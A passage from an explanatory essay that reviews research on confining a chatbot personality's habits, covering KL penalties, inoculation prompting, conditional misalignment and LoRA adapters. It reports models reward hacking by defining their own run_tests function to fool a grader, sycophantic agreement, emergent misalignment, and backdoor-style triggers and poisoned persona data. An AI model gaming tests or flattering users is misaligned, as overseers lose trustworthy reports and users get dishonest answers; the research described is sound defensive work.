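For Qwen3-4B, the forward KL penalty cut goblin mentions outside the training prompt from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. The rise matters because the easiest way to reduce leakage is to teach the habit less well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or flattery on one topic, then tested them on others. For each pair of topics, the rates on the trained and tested topics lay close to a single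 line once transformed by the inverse of the normal distribution function. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so reducing spread this way generally meant learning less. Updating only the last three layers flattened the line for unsafe advice, meaning less spread for the same amount of learning, but made no difference for flattery. PPR reduced spread without weakening the trained habit, at least between system prompts.

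The penalty applied only to replies without a system prompt, but it also protected replies under other system prompts, including a noir detective and an instruction to avoid talking about goblins. The protection was incomplete. A rate of 4.5% is about one reply in 22, and Llama-3.1-8B still cheated in about a quarter of the coding tasks outside its training prompt. For goblins, a distinctive training prompt without any penalty worked better, with the 0.4% rate reported above. Zhao and colleagues don't report combining PPR with a distinctive personality prompt in goblin training.

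The closest they come is a test with four cues, each used as the whole system prompt. One cue told Llama-3.1-8B that it was a homunculus. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, then counted harmful answers to general questions. For the homunculus cue, the rate was 67.0% with the cue present and 27.7% without it. With PPR, these rates were 61.1% and 2.4%. The other cues were a code, a date and a number. When these were absent, PPR cut the rate from 40–49% to below 5%.

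### The same penalty in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues turn the KL penalty round:

loss = RL loss under the training prompt + *w* × average of KL[*f*(· | default prompt, *x*) ‖ *f*₀(· | default prompt, *x*)]

The model in training now also writes replies under the default prompt, and the penalty compares the probability this model gives each token with the probability the frozen copy gives it. The weight *w* was 0.05 in the main experiment.

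The forward version mainly penalizes losing old behaviour, while the reverse version mainly penalizes gaining new behaviour. Suppose a tic goes from 0.1% of default replies to 10%. The forward penalty is about 0.10 and the reverse penalty about 0.37. If the tic instead falls from 10% to 0.1%, the two figures swap. The reverse version suits reinforcement learning better because this kind of training can lead a model to tricks that the original model almost never produced.

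The usual KL penalty, often called policy KL, directly opposes the reward because both apply under the training prompt. In the toy model, policy KL restrains *b* + *c*, while PPR restrains only *b*.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a loophole. The grader called a function named run_tests, and a solution could earn full marks by defining its own version of that function that ran without an error. They trained the model with a prompt describing an expert Python programmer. They then tested it with that prompt, with no system prompt, with "You are a helpful assistant", and with a prompt forbidding reward hacking. The figures are percentages, and the columns for other prompts average the last three.

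| Method | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, others | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard GRPO | 45.4 | 43.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| GRPO with policy KL | 40.7 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 35.8 |
| PPR | 44.2 | 44.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With standard GRPO, the model learned to cheat about half the time, even under the prompt that forbade it (53.6%). Policy KL stopped the cheating but lost most of the improvement in accuracy. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating unevenly and also lost the improvement. Only PPR stopped the cheating and kept the improvement.

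The effect on cheating is far too large to be due to chance, but the accuracy advantage over policy KL is less certain. The test set had 150 problems, so the gap of 3.5 points under the training prompt is about five problems, and PPR's accuracy under that prompt varied by 3.8 points between runs. The comparison also used policy KL at only one weight, and a lower weight might have kept more of the gain.

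The main obstacle to relying on PPR for personalities is that it removed reward hacking under the training prompt too. That is ideal for an exploit, but if the same thing happened to a trait that users had selected, the personality would disappear. The experiment kept better code, which is useful under every prompt, and removed reward hacking, which is never wanted. A personality trait has to survive in one context and stay out of the rest. The supervised experiments achieved this for goblins, but there is no such result for reinforcement learning, which is how OpenAI trained Nerdy.

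Zhao and colleagues suggest that the exploit vanished because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces during training. PPR made cheating rarer everywhere, so training seldom rewarded it. Supervised examples, by contrast, contain the behaviour from the start.

The toy model gives this some support. In reinforcement learning, the push on a tic's log-odds is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the tic's current rate. At a rate of 0.1%, that push is about 600 times weaker than the supervised push in the earlier example. If PPR holds *b* still, only *c* moves and the log-odds climb half as fast, so a rare behaviour takes about twice as long to become common. The runs here lasted 200 updates and could have ended before that happened. But if PPR only delayed hacking, a lighter penalty might have let some of it return. With *w* at 0.01, a fifth of the main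 value, the hacking rate was still at most 0.7%, except under a prompt that explicitly described the exploit and allowed it (7.6%).

A personality may fare better than an exploit because its system prompt asks for the style, so the style appears in the first rollouts and training doesn't have to produce it by chance. A simple experiment would settle the question by rewarding a playful style under a playful prompt, applying PPR under the default prompt, and reporting how often the style appears under each prompt before and after training.

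PPR might also miss the kind of leak OpenAI had, because a pet word that stays rare barely changes the model's output distribution even as it spreads. When the toy model's tic rises from 0.1% to 0.27% of default replies, the reverse penalty is only about 0.001 before it is multiplied by a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.37 for a rise to 10%. The behaviours in these experiments were much more common, spreading to between 28% and 87% of replies when nothing limited them. A developer would therefore still need to count pet words separately.

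### Contrasting examples

Replay is a form of contrast training because the model sees the trait under one prompt and ordinary replies under another. Other researchers have used contrasting examples to confine a behaviour to a topic, and their results are relevant to deciding where to apply the penalty or add the extra data.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful advice. They looked for ways to let the model learn the harmful behaviour on the training topic without it spreading to general conversation. After ordinary training on medical advice, 51.7% of medical answers and 19.8% of general answers were harmful. A KL penalty on the medical examples cut the general rate to 1.6%, but it also cut the medical rate to 35.8%. Mixing in 5% ordinary requests, answered by the original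 model, cut the general rate to 4.9% and left the medical rate at 52.2%.

In a harder test, the model had to learn arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped. It scored between 30% and 38% after normal fine-tuning and at most 1% with the KL penalty. The penalty applied to the same examples the model was meant to learn from, so it prevented the learning, much as policy KL did in the coding experiment. Kaczér and colleagues ran each of these comparisons only once, but the differences are large.

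It also matters who writes the contrasting replies. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep harmful medical advice from spreading. Mixing the examples into training didn't help, and giving them more weight helped but made the model worse at the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples did better, although a trade-off remained. This seems to conflict with the finding that replay works as well as the penalty. The likely reason is that replay uses the model's own replies, and on those the two methods are mathematically almost the same. Training on replies from another source also teaches the model that source's way of writing. Results from Kaczér and colleagues fit this explanation. In their test on security advice, 26.1% of general answers were incoherent when the added replies came from an existing dataset,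 compared with 17.0% when the original model had written them.

Contrasting examples may not always be necessary. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful medical advice, with every request including an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. On general questions, the models gave harmful answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with that instruction and at most 1.0% without it. Adding harmless examples made almost no difference. Containment was weaker for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were harmful without the instruction.

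These cues worked far better than the code, date and number that Zhao and colleagues used, which left harmful answers at 40% or more when the cue was absent. One difference is that the tag instruction changes the form of every reply, while a session number is unrelated to what the model writes. A personality prompt describes the style it is meant to produce, so it is probably closer to the tags. If so, a well-written prompt reduces leakage even before any penalty is added, which agrees with the low leakage from distinctive prompts.

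Contrast data can also make a habit look more confined than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of harmful and harmless examples. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when prompts resembled the harmful examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar leakage when the cue is an invented word.

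### Which prompt to hold fixed

PPR protects the model's behaviour under a reference prompt that the developer must choose. Zhao and colleagues used an empty system prompt. In a commercial assistant, even users who have selected no personality usually get a long system prompt about tools, formatting and safety, so that prompt would be the natural reference. The other selectable personalities need protection too, and they may differ from the default more than the new one does.

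The experiments with contrast data suggest that a single reference is not enough. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on greatest-common-divisor problems in a way that made it sycophantic. Contrasting examples prevented sycophancy on those problems only when they covered the same kind of problem, not when they covered capital cities.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) compared using one neutral prompt with using many, across six combinations of model and traits, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the training examples showed a wanted trait together with an unwanted one, such as French written in capitals, after a prompt requesting the unwanted trait. The remaining 5% showed only the wanted trait. Putting "You are a helpful assistant" before this 5% reduced leakage of the unwanted trait on average, compared with using the request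 on every example, and a variety of neutral prompts reduced it further. For one unwanted trait, a poetic style, the single neutral prompt made leakage worse. To apply this method to a personality, developers would use the personality's own prompt in place of the request, and would train replies without its traits under the default prompt, the other personalities' prompts and a range of unrelated prompts.

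Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that repeating a 5% clean set until it filled a quarter of training worked about as well as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples. When replies in the clean set contained the unwanted trait under neutral prompts, the model learned to use it there, so a developer building such a set from old rollouts would have to remove the tics first. The clean replies also have to show whatever the model should do everywhere. In the experiment with French, clean replies in English left the model speaking little more French than before training.

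Holding many contexts fixed can also hold back improvements that everyone should get. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included a KL penalty on neutral data among its baselines in nine tests where a wanted trait was supposed to spread and an unwanted one was not. The penalty did worst overall of the baselines, even with the best of three weights for each test, because it limits the spread of both traits. It would therefore help confine a personality's style, but it would also limit the spread of any coding skill learned in the same training run.

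The coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues is more encouraging, but it provides little evidence about the penalty's effect under the reference prompt itself. With no system prompt, accuracy was 43.3% before training, 43.3% after standard GRPO and 45.1% with PPR, so standard training produced no gain that the penalty could have reduced. Accuracy rose more clearly under "You are a helpful assistant" (from 37.3% to 42.7%) and under the prompt forbidding reward hacking (from 39.3% to 44.9%), where PPR applied no direct penalty.

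PPR has been tested only on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and only with fixed system prompts as contexts. A larger model might separate personalities more cleanly because it has more capacity for *c*, or it might treat more situations as similar to the training prompt. Long conversations are a harder problem because the penalty covers only replies that directly follow the reference prompt, so it may not affect habits that emerge over a long exchange.

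PPR preserves whatever the frozen copy does, so a default character that already mentions goblins too often will keep doing so. That is a reason to finish and check the default before training any personality. But in the two-stage experiments, finishing the default first made later habits spread more widely, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether PPR still keeps a habit from spreading after such a first stage.

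## Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting asks for an unwanted trait in the training prompts, which can make the trait rarer in the trained model. Two groups of researchers found this independently in 2025, and Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. It changes only the prompts, not the training loss, so unlike PPR it needs no frozen copy of the model and no reference prompt.

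### Spanish in capital letters

The simplest example comes from Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took short maths problems and rewrote the worked answers so that every one was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model both traits, and it then replies to unrelated requests in capitalised Spanish. Suppose the developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. Inoculation takes three steps:

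1. Put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example.
2. Fine-tune as usual, leaving the questions and answers as they are.
3. Remove the system prompt and use the model normally.

After this training, GPT-4.1 almost never answered ordinary chat requests in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Every answer in the training data had both traits, so the data contained no example of either result.

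Inoculating against Spanish separated the two traits less cleanly than inoculating against capitals. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made capitals rarer. After the same inoculation, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered in capitalised English 75% of the time when the test prompt asked it to be concise, but only 35% of the time under "You are a helpful assistant." alone. When inoculated against capitals instead, it answered in uncapitalised Spanish at least 96% of the time under both prompts.

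### Why asking for a trait can stop it spreading

Training changes a model more when the examples differ more from what it would have written. Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt asking for Spanish makes Spanish answers unsurprising, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. If the answers are also in capitals and the prompt doesn't ask for that, the model learns to write in capitals as a general habit.

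In the toy model's earlier fine-tuning example, training raised the tic from 0.1% to 60% under its own prompt and to 3.7% in default replies. Suppose an added instruction raises the tic to 50% before training starts. Training then has to raise the log-odds by only 0.41 to reach 60%, and half of that rise is in *b*, so the default rate ends at 0.12%. If the instruction raises the tic only to 5%, the default rate ends at 0.53%. A stronger instruction protects default replies better, but if it also brings out the wanted trait, it would keep the model from learning that trait generally.

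An experiment with invented associations supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice." and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German answers with "You are Alice." as the prompt, and the model still answered in Spanish when told it was Bob. When they skipped the first stage, fine-tuning with the same prompt led the model to answer in German as Bob too. The prompt therefore worked because of what the model had already learned about Alice. The effect was weaker in a similar test where Alice wrote in capitals.

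### Choosing the instruction

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data. For each, they measured how strongly various prompts brought out the unwanted trait before training and how well the same prompts inoculated against it. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the two.

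| Wanted skill | Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Passing only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Scoring a review higher if it mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies | Harassment | Qwen2-7B base | 0.69 |

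A developer can therefore test candidate instructions on the model before training it and keep the one that brings out the trait most. This works best for discarding bad candidates. In the divisor task, every instruction that didn't elicit sycophancy failed as an inoculation, but three that elicited a lot of it also worked poorly.

The coding task also gave a result that the simple explanation doesn't predict. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B base, a model with no instruction training, on solutions that all cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. Yet none of the prompts had made it cheat before training, so they can't have made the examples unsurprising at the start. Perhaps the model learned early in training to connect the instruction with cheating, which made the later examples unsurprising.

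The method was least reliable against sycophancy. In the training data for the divisor task, the user always proposed a correct answer, and the model praised the user and agreed. Instructions to praise the user made praise rarer after training, but most left the model at least as likely to agree with wrong answers. Instructions about the user being correct did better, though their effect depended heavily on wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

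Adding the instruction to clean data, where the unwanted trait never appeared, did not significantly harm performance on the task itself, so inoculation is a fairly low-risk precaution when a developer suspects a flaw but isn't sure of it. Inoculation did reduce general instruction-following in the model trained on persuasive replies. In two of the six models tested, it also made the model more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour on request. Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, possibly because training changes how the model interprets the instruction.

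### Protecting the core character

Inoculation can also stop a bad habit from changing a model's wider values. In this kind of change, called emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, also starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated topics. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on reward hacking and on odd aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three caused emergent misalignment, and adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it in each case.

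However, the inoculated models kept the narrow habit of writing insecure code even without the prompt, probably because the instruction covered malice but not code. Selectable personalities may therefore need one instruction to protect the core character and another to confine a verbal tic to a single personality.

Anthropic's results concern the core character. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning, and the models learned to exploit flaws in the grading. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, telling the models during training that reward hacking was allowed reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The models reasoned before answering, and the same prompt was in place when they wrote their replies and when training updated the weights.

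These figures are the best evidence that inoculation works in commercial training, but they measure how far misconduct generalised, not whether the method would have kept goblins inside one personality. The tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models behave when they see a similar instruction again. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding the instruction to finished episodes and then fine-tuning on them, but this did not prevent misaligned behaviour, especially in agentic tasks.

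### When a reward teaches the trait

Training on supervised examples stops raising the rate of a feature once the model matches the rate in the examples. Training with a reward keeps raising it until nearly every reply has the rewarded feature. In the toy model, suppose training continues until the tic reaches 99% under the training prompt. Without an inoculation instruction, the default rate ends at about 24%. With an instruction that raises the tic to 50% at the start of training, it ends at about 1%.

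In a short run, the instruction could do harm. A reward pushes about 250 times harder on a tic that appears 50% of the time than on one that appears 0.1% of the time, so without the instruction the tic might never have time to become common. With the instruction, the reward would act on the tic from the first batch, and half of the resulting change would go into *b*.

The few experiments with reinforcement learning have had mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes using GRPO to train a 120-billion-parameter model, with rewards only for dangerous advice. Without any safeguard, the model gave such advice almost all the time, even under a neutral prompt. With inoculation prompts, it mostly stopped doing so under the neutral prompt, although the habit still carried over in at least one run. In the coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, most of the cheating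 remained despite inoculation. The difference might come from the instruction, the length of training or the behaviour itself. A model may link dangerous advice to an explicit request more easily than it links a coding shortcut to one.

### A personality prompt that stays in use

None of these experiments involved selectable personalities, so applying their results here is an inference. A personality's system prompt partly acts like an inoculation prompt, because it instructs the model to show certain traits while training rewards them, but the developer keeps using it after training. If the proposed explanation is right, traits requested in the prompt should carry over less into default replies than traits it doesn't mention.

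The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness but not for creatures, so it could explain why a rewarded reply contained a joke, but not why the joke was so often about a goblin. By this reasoning, the playfulness was more likely than the goblins to stay confined to replies given under that prompt.

A small experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that the prompt would have had to name the creatures, and that "playful" was probably too general to cover goblins. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 25% of answers, up from 10%. Training prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one that told the model to hate them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The result is preliminary, and training on number lists is an unusual way to give a model a preference.

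Other evidence counts against this explanation of the goblin leak. The playful mentor prompt that Zhao and colleagues tested didn't mention goblins either, yet it confined them well. A distinctive prompt can evidently confine a habit it doesn't describe, so the word's absence from OpenAI's prompt may have mattered less than other features of ChatGPT's training.

To write a better prompt, OpenAI would have had to know that its reward favoured creature words, and roughly which ones. It could then have added a sentence during training such as "You mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures whenever you can", checked that the sentence made the model mention creatures more often, and removed it before release. But a developer who knows this much can usually correct the reward instead. Inoculation is more useful when a known flaw is hard to remove, such as a grader that still rewards flattery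 despite attempts to fix it.

An inoculation prompt may work even if the developer doesn't know every detail of the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data in which a secret string triggered misalignment. A prompt saying that the model was malicious only when "an unusual token" appeared largely disabled the trigger, even though it didn't name the string. Telling the model only that training would give it an unusual behaviour was much less effective. For a personality, the equivalent might be a prompt saying that the model has a favourite word it overuses, without naming the word. The owl result suggests that this could be too vague, but it would be easy to try.

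The sycophancy results suggest a similar problem for a warm personality. A prompt for something like ChatGPT's Friendly setting would probably ask for encouragement and perhaps praise. If graders also prefer replies that agree with the user, the model could learn agreement as a general habit, because the prompt didn't ask for it. This would be more harmful than a habit of praise because it affects honesty, which is part of the core character. A developer would need to inoculate specifically against agreeing with mistakes, and to test several wordings.

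### Prompts that bring the trait back

A model keeps what it learned under an instruction even after the instruction is removed. Tan and colleagues saw this in models they had trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The models gave almost no misaligned answers under ordinary prompts, but they gave misaligned answers when told "You write insecure code", and even when told "You write secure code".

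Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. They found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated in the same way misbehaved under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Neither the original model nor one fine-tuned on secure code did.

Their experiment most relevant to personalities involved an unwanted persona. The training data mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions that asked for answers in a distinctive format. Those answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model asked for its name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The prompt suppressed the persona in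 nine of them when they were run without a system prompt.

With the inoculation prompt restored, those nine models gave Hitler's name almost every time, so the persona was much stronger under that prompt than it would have been without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought it back too. A second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, worked better because only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

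This creates two problems for a menu of personalities. The first is that the personality's own prompt would be the most likely trigger. If OpenAI had trained Nerdy with an extra sentence about goblins and then deleted that sentence, the rest of the prompt would still have matched the training context almost word for word. Inoculation might therefore have kept goblins out of default replies but left them in Nerdy's. Other playful personalities could also have brought them back.

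The second problem is that a later ban might trigger the behavior it forbids. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins is sensible for a model that was never inoculated, but it might prompt a model inoculated with a sentence about goblins to mention them. Whether this happens with a harmless tic is unknown, and the results of the Hitler experiment varied too much between models to predict it.

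### Ordinary mixing has the same problem

Conditional misalignment can also arise without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. The model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to general questions 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the training mixture was insecure code.

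The cue can be a subject as well as a format. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question included "in the maritime industry".

Mixtures like these are normal in commercial training, where each personality's examples would be a small part of a large dataset. Testing only the default replies could miss a habit learned this way.

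Training on good behaviour afterwards helps, but may not remove all the misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues followed training on insecure code with training on 10,000 harmless conversations, misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt. They also report that more misalignment remained in MacDiarmid and colleagues' realistic training, where safety training on chat-like prompts removed it from chats but left up to 70% of it on some agentic tests.

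### Predicting which prompts are risky

A developer can't test every possible prompt, so it would help to know which prompts are likely to revive a trait. Similar wording is only a rough guide, as "You write secure code" shows. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal activations instead. It takes the activations at the last token before the reply and measures their cosine similarity to the average over the inoculated training examples.

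They did this for models inoculated against misalignment and for models inoculated against capital letters. In the first group, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with a prompt calling the model malicious. The table shows the rank correlation between how strongly a prompt revived the trait and how similar it was to the training context. The text measure uses a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences to compare each prompt with the inoculation prompt.

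| Trait and model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity failed for capitals, probably because the test included prompts that discouraged them. "Don't use capitals" is close in wording to a request for capitals, but the model can represent the two quite differently. The comparison may favour the activation measure somewhat, since Kwon and colleagues picked the layer with the highest correlation. A correlation also doesn't show that similar activations cause the trait to return.

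The calculation is still useful for deciding what to test. A developer could run it for every selectable personality and for common custom instructions, then focus most of the testing on the prompts closest to the personality that had the faulty training. It is close to the calculation Zhao and colleagues use for a prompt's distance from the default.

### A made-up word instead of an instruction

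*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tests whether a made-up word is safer than ordinary words, which can act as accidental triggers. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general pretraining and its training as an assistant. The researchers added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and midtrained the model on documents about AI systems with a "quarantine" mode. In the documents, the token marks this mode, and the systems behave badly in it and normally the rest of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with the token in the system prompt.

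When tested without the token, the model gave dangerous advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model without the special midtraining. But the token didn't reliably contain the behavior. The ordinary English phrase "quarantine mode" raised the rate to 51%, "simulation mode" to 43% and "sandbox mode" to 38%. Before the model was fine-tuned on dangerous advice, none of these phrases had led it to give any.

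Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the midtraining method on dangerous advice and about equally well on misalignment in general. The midtraining method was also hard to tune. Using 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million made the results worse, and settings chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model did not carry over reliably to a smaller or larger one.

In one reinforcement learning experiment, the reward depended on both giving dangerous advice and following detailed formatting instructions. Adding similar instructions to the test questions made the midtrained models more misaligned, as if the format had become a cue, but barely changed the models trained with ordinary inoculation prompts. Personality training could create similar cues, for example if most of the playful examples are also short or full of emoji.

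### Explanation or marker

Inoculation may also appear to work because the model is trained with one prompt and tested with another. A fixed training prompt can confine what the model learns to contexts where that prompt is present, whether or not the prompt describes what is learned. Researchers call this conditionalization. It makes inoculation look more selective than it is, because removing the prompt may suppress every trained trait, including the wanted ones.

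Training with an irrelevant prompt can show whether the prompt's meaning matters, and in tests by two groups it did. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" performed much worse than requests to cheat. Tan and colleagues tried a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

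In other experiments, markers that didn't describe the bad behaviour still had a substantial effect. In Saxena's experiments, a harmless instruction about start and end tags was enough to contain the effects of training on bad medical advice. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* includes a control in which the documents describe quarantine mode as harmless, for instance as a mode where the model relates everything to baking. These documents lowered misalignment by about 9 percentage points on advice questions and 13 on other tests, compared with about 32 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. So in that experiment, roughly a third of the first effect and two-thirds of the second didn't depend on describing the bad behaviour.

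Conditionalization is a problem for inoculation research, but developers of selectable personalities partly want it, because a playful style should depend on the playful prompt. Like a KL penalty on neutral data, however, it can also hold back improvements meant for every personality. Training with many rewordings of the prompt weakens this dependence and often brings the wanted traits back into default replies, but the unwanted traits tend to return too.

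### Inoculating only some examples

A more selective method is to add the instruction only to the examples that show the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. Without inoculation, the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they attached a request for Spanish to the Spanish half alone, the model reliably answered in French. Similarly, Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that a few clean examples under varied neutral prompts reduce leakage.

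Replies that mention goblins would be easy to find with a word search. The developer would attach the instruction about creatures to those replies and leave the plain Nerdy prompt on the rest, so the model would also train on examples of how Nerdy is supposed to sound. That should help keep the tic out of Nerdy itself. Sycophantic replies are harder to find, because someone has to know which of the user's claims are wrong.

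In reinforcement learning, this sorting can only happen after the model has written its replies, so the model would write under one prompt and train under another. Anthropic tried adding instructions to finished episodes and it didn't work, which is a reason for caution. Recontextualisation, a variant described by Dubiński and colleagues, makes this kind of switch deliberately. The model writes replies under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had allowed misbehaviour. This teaches the model to behave well even when it has permission not to. A developer could ask for a nerdy reply without creatures, then train the model on that reply under a prompt that permits creatures.

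### Training on the model's own replies

Conditional misalignment may also be weaker when a model trains on replies it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt, because the prompt was already enough to produce those replies. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was used again, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. The improvement was large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

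Including reasoning in the training examples also helped. After training on another model's plain answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned replies 18.4% of the time under the restored prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the examples included the reasoning behind each wrong answer, which might include a note that the user had asked for a wrong answer. The rate was still only 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left the empty tags around it, so the text itself accounts for a fairly small part of the fall.

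These results may partly explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic, where the models wrote their own replies and reasoned first. In personality training through reinforcement learning, the model would also write its own replies, and might also reason first.

### Consistency training as a repair

A developer can also repair the model after inoculation. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a request, such as one with a troublesome system prompt and one without. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used it on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to give dangerous advice about extreme sports under an inoculation prompt. The models were almost never misaligned without the prompt, but they gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when it was restored.

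To repair the model, the developer first has it answer 200 requests with no system prompt. The developer then adds the inoculation prompt before each request, leaves the answers unchanged, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs for one pass. This cut misalignment under the restored prompt by 96% to 100%. Filtering out bad answers first, which left about 126 pairs, worked equally well. The same amount of ordinary instruction training helped only partly.

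The repair also worked on prompts that it hadn't used. Gautam and colleagues tried paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and prompts that hinted at a reckless character without describing the behaviour. At most 3% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on bad medical and financial advice gave similar results, except that bluntly asking them to be malicious still had some effect.

Replay and PPR preserve the model's default replies, whereas this method trains the model to give those replies under another prompt. Using it on a personality's own prompt would therefore erase the personality. A developer would have to use different target replies, such as nerdy ones with the creatures edited out, or apply the repair only to other prompts that bring back the tic. The activation measure from Kwon and colleagues could help find those prompts. The default replies must also be free of the tic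 already, or the method will copy it.

A repair aimed at one personality might also weaken others. In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues placed facts from a famous person's life in the prompt, which can lead a model to take on that person's identity. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to ignore such facts about Hitler, and it then stopped taking on the identity of any of the 44 people and characters in the test, including harmless ones. This result is good for safety, and it may not apply to menu personalities, which are styles rather than identities. But a developer who repairs one personality this way should check that the others still work.

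## A separate adapter for each personality

PPR and inoculation prompting both train weights that every personality uses, and are meant to limit the effects of that training. With separate adapters, training changes only the parameters added for one personality. The server switches on a personality's adapter when a user selects it, and runs the original model when the user selects none.

In the toy model's terms, freezing every original weight holds all of *b* fixed, and the adapter supplies *c* from outside.

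### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices. A matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns turns an input *x*, a list of *n* numbers, into a list of *m* numbers. Full fine-tuning replaces *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* has as many entries as *W* itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires Δ*W* to have a low rank *r*, which means that all its columns are combinations of the same *r* columns. Any such matrix is the product of a matrix *B* with *m* rows and *r* columns and a matrix *A* with *r* rows and *n* columns. The layer's output is then

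*y* = *Wx* + γ*BAx*

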